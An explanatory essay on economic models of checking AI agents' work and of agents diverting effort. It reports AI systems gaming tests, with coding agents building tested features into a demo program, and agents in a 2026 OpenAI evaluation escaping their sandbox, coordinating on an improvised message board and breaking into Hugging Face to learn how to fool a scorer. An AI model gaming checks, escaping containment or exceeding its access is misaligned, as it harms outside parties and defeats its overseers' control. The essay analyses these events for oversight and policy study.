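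The proof takes the amount of deployment as given and assumes that deployers are alike, that they choose independently, and that each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The result follows easily from those assumptions, but they don't determine how large the shortfall is. Customers who pay more for checked work would reduce it, and the footnote doesn't account for them.

The proof also assumes that one deployer's effort helps all the others, because checking produces tools, precedents and knowledge that they can use. This makes ϑ hard to raise to 1 through the courts, which can make a company pay for the damage its own agents do but don't credit it for accidents that its published tests prevented elsewhere. Rewarding that benefit would require a subsidy or some other funding, even if liability were perfect.

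In a related calculation in the paper, a firm spends more on verification when liability is stricter or when it deploys more agents, and less when its agents are better aligned. This reduction is sensible for each firm, but a run of well-behaved models would lead firms to cut the checks that might catch a worse one.

### How automation could erode expertise

So far the model has treated experience as fixed. The authors expect it to decline, for two reasons.

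One is the "Missing Junior Loop", the loss of the entry-level work that would have trained future reviewers. In the simplest version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work (T_m) and on simulated practice (T_sim), and fades at a rate d, so it eventually settles at

S_nm = (T_m + T_sim) / d

Suppose people spend 40% of their time on routine work and none on simulated practice, and experience fades at 20% a year. Experience settles at 0.4 / 0.2, or 2, the specialist's level in the example. If automation cuts routine work to 10% of people's time, experience will eventually fall to 0.5. At the same wage, checking the payment system would then cost $24,000 instead of $6,000, well above even the $8,000 budget. Experience would fall gradually, to about 1.05 after five years, when the check would cost about $11,400. If simulated practice were as good as real work,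 spending 30% of people's time on it would prevent the decline.

As evidence, Catalini, Hui and Wu cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers. They also cite Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, in which trainee surgeons resorted to "shadow learning" to acquire skills that their official training no longer gave them. Both findings fit the theory, but neither measures whether fewer people can now check an AI system's work.

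The other process is the "Codifier's Curse". When a senior lawyer corrects an agent's draft contract, the correction becomes data that the next agent can learn from. In the model, proprietary knowledge grows in proportion to the time experts spend on steering and checking, and that knowledge lowers c_A, so experts help automate their own field. An expert who refused would gain little, because a competitor with similar experience would take the money and provide the same corrections.

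The corrections behind the curse could also help reviewers. Elsewhere, Catalini, Hui and Wu urge companies to collect logs of failures, near misses and corrections because these make checking cheaper. The lawyer's corrections could train a better drafting agent, but they could also show the next reviewer where such agents often fail. The formula for c_H has no term for this knowledge, so the model can represent the benefit only as a shorter feedback time. It is an open question whether experts' corrections widen or narrow the measurability gap.

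### The policies the authors propose

Catalini, Hui and Wu want governments to treat verification as a public good by funding registries of incidents and outcomes, certified datasets, standard tests, and audit formats that work across companies. Firms have an incentive to keep their records of failures secret because the records give them an advantage, so other firms repeat the same mistakes. Governments would also subsidize independent specialists under this proposal to attack widely used systems and publish what they find.

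Catalini, Hui and Wu propose replacing the lost apprenticeships with "flight simulators for work", in which people practise on realistic cases, including rare emergencies. Governments already subsidize such training in aviation, medicine and defence. They acknowledge that agents could automate any task that a simulator reproduced perfectly. Simulated practice can therefore bring people up to the frontier of existing knowledge but not beyond it.

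Provenance records would show which model did a piece of work, what tools and data it used and who approved it, with digital signatures to reveal tampering. They would make it cheaper to investigate a failed payment system, but they can't show that the rewrite was correct. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend keeping these records on blockchains. Catalini founded MIT's Cryptoeconomics Lab, so he has some professional stake in the idea. Ordinary signed logs might provide much of the same benefit.

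Finally, Catalini, Hui and Wu want liability to cover tail risks. Operators of commercial agents above a certain level of autonomy would have to post financial guarantees in proportion to their scale and potential harm, through compulsory insurance or capital requirements like those for banks. Regulators would first have to require standard incident reports and auditable records, because insurers can't price a risk they know nothing about. Catalini, Hui and Wu concede that private capital may be unable to insure the systemic effects of near-AGI systems. This is a serious concession, because firms have the least incentive to prepare for those losses.

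Catalini, Hui and Wu suggest a limit for firms that resembles a fixed ceiling on risk. The amount of work that is both unchecked and misaligned is (1 − τ) × (1 − s_v) × L_a, where τ is alignment, s_v is here the checked share of deployed work, and L_a is agent labour. A firm with alignment of 0.95 that checks 60% of its agents' work would produce 20 units of unchecked, misaligned work for every 1,000 units of agent labour. If its ceiling were 10, it could deploy only 500 units, or 1,000 if it raised the checked share to 80%. This ties growth directly to oversight, but nobody can yet measure alignment on such a scale, and the formula gives the same weight to an error that ruins a spreadsheet as to one that ruins a power station.

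Catalini and Wu have since emphasized different parts of this program. In *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, slides for a California state senator's town hall, Wu (2026) recommends funding verification as a public good, making firms liable for unchecked output, and rebuilding training around supervised apprenticeships and simulated practice. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, Catalini lists retraining, open-source models, public data on failures, and better conditions for start-ups. He wants markets to price the new risks, but he doubts that governments can usefully write safety mandates in advance, because technology changes faster than legislation. That doubt is in tension with the paper's calls for compulsory insurance and for barriers against foreign AI services that lack safety certification. Compulsory insurance would leave the choice of safety measures to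 firms and insurers, but someone would still have to write the certification standards in advance.

### Weaknesses of the model

Catalini, Hui and Wu did not calibrate their curves to data. They take wages and verification budgets as given, assign no unit to experience, and use illustrative numbers in their charts. Most of their propositions therefore give only the direction of an effect, and some are true almost by definition, such as the proposition that a larger budget makes more tasks affordable to check. Their claim that the measurability gap is "structurally destined to widen" depends on assumptions about how fast agents improve and how fast expertise fades.

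Some evidence supports the directions of the model's predictions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people engaged more with checking an AI system's output when checking took less effort (a lower c_H) or when the consequences of an error were more salient (a higher B). The same book warns that nearly all such evidence predates today's long-running agents. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* cites a randomized trial in which experienced programmers were about 19% slower with AI tools, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. The tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows that checking and correcting can take more time than an agent saves.

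Feedback latency is a questionable measure of the cost of checking. A specialist might need only three hours to examine a payment system whose errors take 40 hours to appear. Catalini, Hui and Wu answer that the firm is also paying the specialist to take responsibility until the outcome is known. But the price of taking responsibility should depend on how likely a failure is and how much it would cost, and the formula includes neither. It therefore makes a trivial decision whose outcome takes ten years to emerge far more expensive to check than the design of a dam that might burst tomorrow.

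The model's formulas leave out the paper's central bottleneck, a shortage of expert hours for checking AI work. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that these hours will run out, which is plausible given how thinly reviewers at software firms already spread their attention. But in the formulas, each task has its own checking cost, which stays the same whether a firm deploys ten agents or ten million. A shortage would have to appear as a higher wage, and the core model holds the wage fixed.

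The model also ties checking to human time. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check AI work as fixed by biology. The paper itself is more careful, since it allows better tools to shorten the feedback time and recognizes that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are far easier to check than to produce. But it also counts any check that becomes measurable, such as an automated software test, as execution from then on, so verification remains a human bottleneck partly by definition. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), a separate theory of how firms combine AI services, points out that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, verification costs should matter less as the tools improve.

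### How far machine checks can be trusted

Catalini, Hui and Wu allow for AI systems as checkers. A firm then pays the expert's price or the AI checker's price, whichever is lower, and the AI checker gets cheaper as computing power grows. They call the resulting confidence an illusion, because a checker that resembles the agent will miss the same mistakes. To represent this, they multiply the rate at which alignment decays by a penalty much greater than 1.

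Catalini, Hui and Wu assume the penalty instead of estimating it, and their mathematics has a flaw. The penalty multiplies the measurability gap, but cheap AI checks shrink the measured gap. If that gap closes completely, the penalty is multiplied by zero and has no effect. To express their warning, the model would need to separate the work that checks appear to cover from the work they actually cover.

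Recent tests suggest that machine checks are useful but uneven. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) presents an AI verifier that judges whether agents have completed their tasks. Running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was right about 94% of the tasks it judged complete, and it recognized 97% of the tasks that were complete. A competing verifier that read only the agent's own response never scored above 0.70 on a measure that combines these two rates. The better verifier could inspect what the agent had done, which suggests that a checker's independence depends partly on its evidence as well as its model. *VeriHarness* (2026) takes a similar approach, using the same model for the work and the checking but testing each of the agent's claims against evidence.

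Machine checks can also be poor value. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent solved 75.5% of its tasks without step-by-step verification and 76.0% when a verifier chose among five candidate actions at every step, which cost 2.32 times as much. Each additional task solved therefore required extra spending equal to the cost of about 264 attempts without verification. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) predicts that firms will automate low-risk checks and reserve people's attention for high-risk ones, which seems a better use of money than verifying everything.

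In the payment system example, whether to hire the specialist depends on how good the AI check is. Suppose the check costs $20 and catches 30% of the expected harm. That leaves $5,600 of expected harm, so even a fully liable company would rightly decide not to hire the $6,000 specialist as well. If the check actually caught only 10%, it would leave $7,200, and the company should have hired the specialist. The right decision changes at a catch rate of about 25%. Stricter liability would give the company a reason to find out whether its AI checker catches more than that, but the company would still need a way to measure it.

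### Published criticism and Catalini's answers

In *Import AI 447*, a March 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the paper's warning seriously and called the paper fun, but wondered whether parts of it were "theory slop". He thought the economic theory sections read like AI-generated text and seemed to be there more for show than to support the argument, though he added that there was no real way to know. Catalini, Hui and Wu thank ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for work on the manuscript and say that the human authors provided "intent and verification". However the paper was written, its main argument needs only the two cost formulas and the budget out of its many equations.

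A blogger took up Clark's phrase in *Theory Slop*, a longer critique also drafted with AI. *Theory Slop* argues that an AGI that still needs people to check its work is a contradiction. This is only partly right. A very capable agent may still pursue something other than what its owner wants, so ability alone doesn't remove the need for checking. But if AI systems become that capable, some should also make good checkers, and Catalini, Hui and Wu's case then depends on how strongly the checkers' mistakes overlap with the agents'.

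Another objection in the critique is that the paper does not credit Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one faulty component can destroy the value of a whole product. Kremer's work is relevant, but the paper's production formula works differently. In that formula, unchecked work adds nothing to useful output but does not destroy the value of the work that firms have checked.

The blogger's most useful objection is that lawyers, doctors and engineers already risk their licences if they sign off on work they haven't checked. The model can accommodate this, because the risk of losing a licence raises the verification budget, and Catalini, Hui and Wu expect firms to hire experts where liability is high. Still, the objection means the Runaway Risk Zone should be smaller in licensed professions than in software, where most people who approve an agent's work have no licence to lose.

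Catalini came closest to replying in an interview with Farsight, which raised two other objections. Asked whether new tools for overseeing AI would themselves need checking, he agreed that they could introduce new risks. He proposed choosing tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals people can audit, and making companies bear the cost of the remaining risk. He answered the suggestion that the theory fits only software by saying that feedback is fastest there, and that legal due diligence, financial modelling and medical triage will follow as more of the work becomes measurable. He may be right, but better measurement would make some of that work easier to check as well as to automate, and his formulas do not determine which would happen faster.

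## Pinter's model of market discipline over AI agents

While Catalini, Hui and Wu ask how much firms will pay to check their agents, Gabor Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices alone could restrain agents that their owners cannot fully direct. Pinter works at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, but the paper gives his own views. He studies diversion, which occurs when an AI agent uses resources for something its owner did not want, such as using computing time to pass a test without solving the underlying problem. He concludes that prices discourage diversion, but the risk of a shared disaster can weaken their effect.

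### How an agent divides its capacity

Each firm in the model gives an agent an amount A of AI capacity. The agent puts part of it into useful work and diverts the rest, b. The firm's owner knows the agent's objective but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The firm then hires workers to work alongside the AI services it receives after diversion. Finally, with probability q, a common loss hits the whole economy, and people keep only a fraction ρ of their income. q rises with X, the total diversion by all agents, because diversion can damage other firms, as in the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

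The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)·Π + ψ·log(1 + b/b0)

Π is the firm's profit, and m(X) = 1 − q + ρq is the share of it that the firm can expect to keep once the common loss is taken into account. The other term is a proxy score, an apparent achievement that is worth nothing to the owner. ψ is the weight the agent gives to this score, and b0 determines how quickly further diversion stops adding much to it. The agent diverts capacity up to the point where

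m(X)·Π_a = ψ/(b0 + b)

The left side is the expected profit from one more unit of useful work (Π_a is the marginal profit), and the right side is what one more unit of diversion adds to the score.

Suppose ψ is 10 and b0 is 1. If the marginal profit is 2 and there is no common risk, the agent diverts 4 units, because 10/(1 + 4) = 2. If useful AI work becomes scarcer and the marginal profit rises to 2.5, diversion falls to 3. If the marginal profit stays at 2 but common risk cuts the retained share to 0.8, useful work is worth 1.6 to the agent and diversion rises to 5.25. These figures hold other prices fixed. The agent would divert nothing if the marginal profit were 10 or more and there were no common risk, so an agent can have a misaligned objective without acting on it.

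When all agents divert more, useful AI work becomes scarcer. Firms then want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining useful AI becomes more profitable at the margin. With the production figures in Pinter's main example, if all agents halved their useful work, output and wages would fall by 13% and the marginal profit from useful AI would rise by 74%. But that profit would rise by 59% even if wages didn't change, because each firm would be short of useful AI. The labour market therefore contributes only a small part of the restraint.

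Another of his examples supports the same conclusion. The share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55%, so wages restrain agents less. But diversion still falls, from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because useful AI work has become more profitable. This assumes that firms don't respond by installing more AI.

### Low and high diversion

Each agent takes the common risk as given, since its own diversion barely affects the total. Expectations of low and high diversion can both be self-fulfilling. If agents expect little diversion elsewhere, they expect firms to keep most of their profit, which makes useful work attractive, so they divert little. If they expect a lot of diversion, they expect firms to lose most of their profit, which makes the proxy score more attractive, so they divert heavily.

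Pinter's main example has three equilibria, in which expectations and behaviour match and agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The middle equilibrium is unstable because small errors in agents' expectations would grow. At 3%, the chance of the common loss is about 14% and firms can expect to keep 86% of their profit. At 87%, the loss is nearly certain and firms can expect to keep about 2%.

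The example has three equilibria only because the disaster is so severe, destroying 99% of output. There is only one equilibrium whenever

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b0) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1

where ξ measures how sharply risk rises with diversion and γ how much output depends on useful AI. The left side is about 1.7 in the example. If the loss destroyed half of output instead, it would be 0.86, and only a low-diversion equilibrium would remain.

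When the loss is that severe, small changes in alignment could have a large effect. As the proxy weight rises from the example's 0.023 to about 0.027, diversion in the low equilibrium grows to roughly 15% of capacity. Above that weight, the low equilibrium disappears, leaving only one in which agents divert about 90%. The model doesn't describe how an economy would move from one equilibrium to the other.

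### Why firms may install too much AI

Owners choose how much capacity to install before the agents start work. They foresee what their own agents will do but take wages and common risk as given, so no owner has a reason to count how its own expansion affects either. When all firms expand, they bid up wages, which makes useful AI work less profitable and encourages diversion. Diversion also makes the common loss more likely, which encourages more diversion and exposes everyone to a greater risk of losing income.

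In one of Pinter's examples, firms install 1 unit of capacity each, although welfare would be highest at about 0.86. If firms commit to hiring before agents divide their capacity, the wage effect drops out of the comparison, but the two risk effects still make investment excessive. The strongest argument for cutting capacity is therefore the ordinary externality that diversion at one firm endangers the others.

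### A charge on AI capacity

The conclusion can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose a final product combines software with devices, and software agents divert 61% of their capacity while device agents divert only 0.25%. If device makers install more AI, they produce more devices and software becomes relatively scarce, so its price rises and useful work becomes more attractive to the software agents. In this example, the software agents' diversion falls by more than the device agents' diversion rises, so total diversion falls and welfare improves. Device makers install too little AI because they don't take into account the useful work it brings about in the software sector.

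A charge on AI capacity therefore helps in one sector and hurts in the other. Pinter considers a charge on each unit of capacity installed, with the revenue returned to households. The table gives the effects per unit of charge, starting from zero.

| Effect on | Charge on software | Charge on devices | Charge on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software capacity | −0.440 | +0.021 | −0.419 |
| Device capacity | +0.019 | −0.484 | −0.465 |
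| Total diversion | −0.279 | +0.024 | −0.256 |
| Human welfare | +0.029 | −0.007 | +0.022 |

The welfare effects are small in this example. A charge equal to 10% of the average marginal cost of installation benefits people as much as a 0.078% rise in consumption if it applies to software alone, and a 0.047% rise if it applies to both sectors. If it applies only to devices, it harms them as much as a 0.032% fall in consumption.

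Pinter repeated the exercise with 27 combinations of proxy weights. Expanding device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14, so in the other 11 the extra production was worth the extra risk. A small charge on both sectors raised welfare in all 27. But the benefit of expanding devices disappears if device agents have more lasting opportunities to game their tests, or if buyers can easily substitute devices for software. In these examples, a regulator who didn't know which sector was which would do better to charge both. Setting a separate rate for each would require careful estimates that nobody has made.

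### Spending on verification

In an extension of the model, owners can pay for verification that makes diversion less rewarding, such as hidden tests that give an agent no credit for code that only appears to work. Verification of intensity s multiplies the proxy weight by e^(−s), and its cost rises with the square of s.

In Pinter's model, more verification alone need not raise welfare, whereas Catalini, Hui and Wu concluded that deployers check too little. An owner who verifies more expects to gain useful AI work at the current wage. But when all owners verify more, production expands and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and partly undoes the reduction in diversion. Without common risk, people would be slightly better off if all firms verified a little less. With common risk, verification at one firm also protects the others, so more verification could raise or lower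 welfare overall.

A coordinated shift of spending from capacity to verification raises welfare. In the numerical example, firms install about 1.2 units of capacity, of which agents divert 0.44, and verification takes about 27% of total spending on capacity and verification. Suppose all firms raise verification, s, by 0.01 and cut capacity by about 0.0054 units, which leaves their spending almost unchanged. If common risk also stayed the same, useful work would not change, and the entire cut would fall on diverted capacity. But lower diversion also reduces the risk, which protects people's income and makes useful work more attractive to agents.

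This is the paper's most useful result for deciding how to fund oversight, because it suggests that firms could pay for more checking by buying slightly less AI. But firms would have to act together, and the proof covers only small changes. A subsidy for verification would affect spending differently and need its own analysis. The model also assumes that a given amount of verification stays effective, which is doubtful as AI models become harder to monitor.

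### Estimates from language models

To get a sense of the magnitudes, Pinter asked language models for plausible parameter values in a hypothetical British economy of 10,000 identical software firms over one year. He asked how much capacity agents would divert if there were no common risk, how likely a common loss would be if they diverted 10%, and how much income people would keep after such a loss. He collected three responses each from recent versions of GPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini, although he could not verify which versions produced them.

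In the central answers, the chance of a common loss at 10% diversion is between 0.5% and 2.5%, and the share of income retained is between 80% and 90%. With these inputs, Pinter's model has a single equilibrium in all twelve cases. Agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity, and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3%, so the expected loss is at most about a quarter of 1% of income a year. Common risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

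This is very weak evidence that diversion is low. The language models supplied the low diversion figures themselves, and the calculation only added the effect of common risk. The models also defined diversion differently, some as gaming tests inside a firm and others as interference with shared systems. Some responses mentioned earlier messages, although each was supposed to come from a fresh chat. Because models' mistakes overlap so much, twelve answers from four models also provide much less evidence than twelve independent opinions would.

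The pessimistic answers were very different, with two of the models' 36 scenarios implying loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter also found that combining certain values from within one response's ranges would produce three equilibria, though no model proposed that combination. The exercise is more useful for identifying which quantities to measure than for estimating them.

### Whether agents respond to profit

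Price discipline works only if the agent gives some weight to its firm's profit. In the worked example, with a marginal profit of 2 and no common risk, an agent that counted only half the profit would divert 9 units instead of 4. An agent that cared only about its score would divert all its capacity, whatever happened to prices. Pinter suggests an agent might value profit because the firm's revenue pays for its computing budget. The agent would also need to know enough about revenue and labour costs to notice when useful work became more valuable.

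There is good evidence that agents pursue proxies. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, had two coding agents rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In six runs without access to the researchers' tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of 222 tests. In seven of the twelve runs with access, the agents passed 221 or 222 tests but built some of the tested features into a demonstration program, leaving the corresponding parts of the library unused or missing. In one of those seven, the agent delivered no library. Ma and colleagues leave open how common this behaviour is in other agents and tasks.

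The evidence that agents respond to profit is much weaker. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) argues that economists can plausibly treat an agent as maximising the user's payment minus the cost of doing the task, partly because training may give the agent its provider's goals. But that is the provider's profit, and Pinter's model requires the agent to value the profit of the firm that uses it. The two can conflict, for example when a provider saves money by having its agent do less work.

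Direct tests have mostly found no response to incentives. *Artificial Effort* (2026) reports that offering language models money in the prompt had no detectable effect on their accuracy. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) estimated which outcomes seven models preferred, then offered those outcomes as rewards. The models did no better work for outcomes they ranked highly. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), describing incentives to an agent had no measurable effect across 60 tasks. Sending the more valuable tasks to a larger model did raise success to the maximum, but at nearly five times the cost.

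These experiments tested promises made in a prompt, and training could still give an agent a lasting tendency to serve its firm's business. But price discipline requires the agent to change its behaviour when the value of useful work changes, and none of the experiments showed this. The result with the larger model suggests a more plausible mechanism, in which owners respond to prices by spending more on the work that has become valuable. Prices would then restrain diversion only as far as owners could detect it.

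Pinter's main model also treats each agent as too small to affect wages or risk, whereas many firms get their agents from the same few developers. In an extension, one controller directs the agents of many firms. It gains from diversion because diversion lowers demand for workers, which reduces its clients' wage bills. If labour's share of output is 40% and one controller serves every firm, this gain has the same effect as raising the proxy weight by two-thirds. But the controller also takes into account that diversion endangers all its clients, so concentration can increase or reduce diversion.

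### Whether people could recover from the loss

The model's common loss takes the same fraction of everyone's income and never takes all of it, since ρ must be greater than zero. Real accidents often harm only a few people. If a loss fell mainly on people who own no share in firms that use AI, firms would expect to keep nearly all their profit, so the risk would do little to encourage further diversion. That would not help the victims, and prices would give the agents no incentive to avoid harming them.

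The model also assumes that a disaster reduces profit but not the agent's proxy score. If it cut both by the same proportion, risk would no longer lead the agent to divert more. In the worked example, cutting both by 20% leaves diversion at 4 units instead of 5.25. Equal cuts would remove the high-diversion equilibrium, but diversion would still harm others.

Whether a loss is survivable matters more for catastrophic risk. Human welfare in the model includes the term q·log ρ, the probability of the loss multiplied by the logarithm of the share of income that remains. By this measure, a disaster that destroys 99% of income is only about 6.6 times as bad as one that destroys half. If nothing remained, the logarithm would be minus infinity, so any chance of the disaster would outweigh any benefit from AI. The model therefore can't be used to decide how much risk of human extinction is worth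 accepting, and a fixed limit on that risk would have to come from outside it.

In a multi-period version of the model, a disaster temporarily improves discipline. After a loss of 20% of income, households can afford less AI, which makes useful AI work scarcer and more profitable. Diversion falls from 10% of capacity to about 7.5%, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%. Households then rebuild their AI capacity, and the risk returns. This correction doesn't help if people can't recover from the disaster.

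## The 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and what it cost

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. OpenAI had decided how closely to watch the test, but Hugging Face, which had no part in that decision, bore some of the cost.

### The attack

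Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of the agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, on a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The main break-in lasted from July 11 to July 13, when Hugging Face cut the agents off.

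The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the required answers without solving the exercises. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how to fool the program. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores. The attack was diversion in Pinter's sense, since OpenAI paid for computing power that the agents used for something worthless to the company.

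### Which safeguards were running

OpenAI ran the test on isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and a security tool monitored its research network. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out dangerous cyber activity. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure, on July 21, that the test was supposed to measure the most the models could do. The agents also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewer used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that its production setup could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during these exercises.

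The monitors that read agents' chains of thought were not running either, although OpenAI already used them on many training runs and most internal coding. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI switched off the filters because blocking attacks would spoil a test of how well a model can attack. That doesn't justify leaving out the monitors, which can read the agent's reasoning without changing the result.

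Cost may have been a factor. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and that its new, more elaborate monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On June 27, an alert led security staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents then overloaded a shared software service, which failed on July 4. OpenAI opened a security incident, paused some evaluations, repaired the service, and resumed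 cyber evaluations on July 7.

Forbidden internet access endangered outsiders but did not stop the tests, while an outage in OpenAI's own systems did. A firm that responds mainly to its own losses would behave this way. But the outage also led investigators to evidence that agents had gained administrator access, so OpenAI may have been responding to a clearer warning.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasizes that OpenAI connected its own agents to the attack only on July 20, about a week after the break-in. Hugging Face, the victim, had therefore provided and paid for the oversight that ended the attack.

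### Who bore the costs

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face had to contain the intrusion, replace credentials and reconstruct what happened. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face's security team access to its models for cyber defence. This access has some value but doesn't compensate Hugging Face for the staff time.

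The incident did less harm to other outsiders. The agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. JFrog, which makes the software service that the agents had compromised, had to fix flaws in its product. OpenAI reported no evidence of wider damage to the other services.

The incident also harmed OpenAI. On July 19, agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, which it then had to rebuild. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack and the models derived from it, and brought in the security firm CrowdStrike. Its August posts describe "great cost and delays to frontier research" but give no dollar amount.

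OpenAI reported that the incident did not affect customers' data or its products, so customers had little reason to punish the company. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by September, heavy use of the new Astra model had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Some customers may have left because of the incident, but losing them costs a company little when it is already turning buyers away.

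### Why a small bill is a weak deterrent

Perfil's *La carta de Amodei* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in a September essay that the incident had caused no injuries and minimal losses, but warned that such behaviour could lead to catastrophic harm. If OpenAI had to pay only for the damage its agents actually did, the deterrent would be too weak, because the amount would reflect a lucky outcome rather than the risk the company had taken.

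Suppose, with invented figures, that 999 out of 1,000 such escapes cost outsiders $200,000 each, while one disables a group of hospitals and costs $10 billion. The average harm is about $10.2 million per escape. A company with $1 billion in assets could pay the $200,000 in full but only a tenth of the $10 billion. Its average payment would be about $1.2 million, less than an eighth of the average harm. A manager who judged the risk from past bills would put it at $200,000 per escape.

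Suppose that monitoring a test costs $200,000 and removes a 5% chance of an escape. Society gains from the monitoring because it prevents $510,000 of expected harm. The company would save only $60,000 in expected damages, so it would not buy the monitoring for that reason alone. But if an escape also forced the company to halt research at a cost of $20 million, its expected saving would rise to $1.06 million, well above the cost of the monitoring.

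The cost of interrupted research was probably a stronger deterrent for OpenAI than any claim Hugging Face could have made. But it is unreliable, because the company largely decides for itself how long to pause the research. If it expects to resume quickly after an escape, it has less reason to pay for prevention.

### The terms of the outside investigation

In July, executives at other AI companies pressed OpenAI for more details (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. METR took no payment but accepted what it valued at about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models.

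The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions about the incident and the weeks before it, including one that OpenAI had added. They could ask which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether the agents concealed their actions. The scope did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in or the quality of OpenAI's planned remedies. The investigation therefore could not judge whether OpenAI had spent too little on oversight.

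OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

This was much less access than METR had asked for in general proposals it published in July. The Decoder reports that METR wanted outside investigators to be able to run the models involved, examine training data and interview staff, and that it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months. The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI cooperated in other ways. It had planned a two-day visit, but invited the investigators back twice and supplied far more transcripts after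 they pointed out gaps.

There was too much material for three people to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that the model made errors and often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule this out. Investigators with more time, or with an equally capable model from another developer, could have reduced these problems.

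Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted compulsory inquiries, with the kind of access that US investigators have after a plane crash. METR disclosed that it depends on good relations with developers and knew its report might discourage them from inviting investigators after future incidents. It says this affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions.

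Paying METR would not solve this, because a developer could still decline to invite it next time. Permanent outside evaluators with a right of access would at least not depend on the developer's invitation.

### The pauses and the new safeguards

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. It cited both the incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability defined in its safety policy.

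OpenAI also began requiring chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors raise the most serious kind of alert, staff are now expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the staff on call had let a suspicious test continue.

The second pause, of OpenAI's most capable models, lasted from September 20 to October 1. It followed a separate event in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI had also disclosed that agents had accessed government websites without authorization (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 28 the company said it was holding back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".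 It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behaviour.

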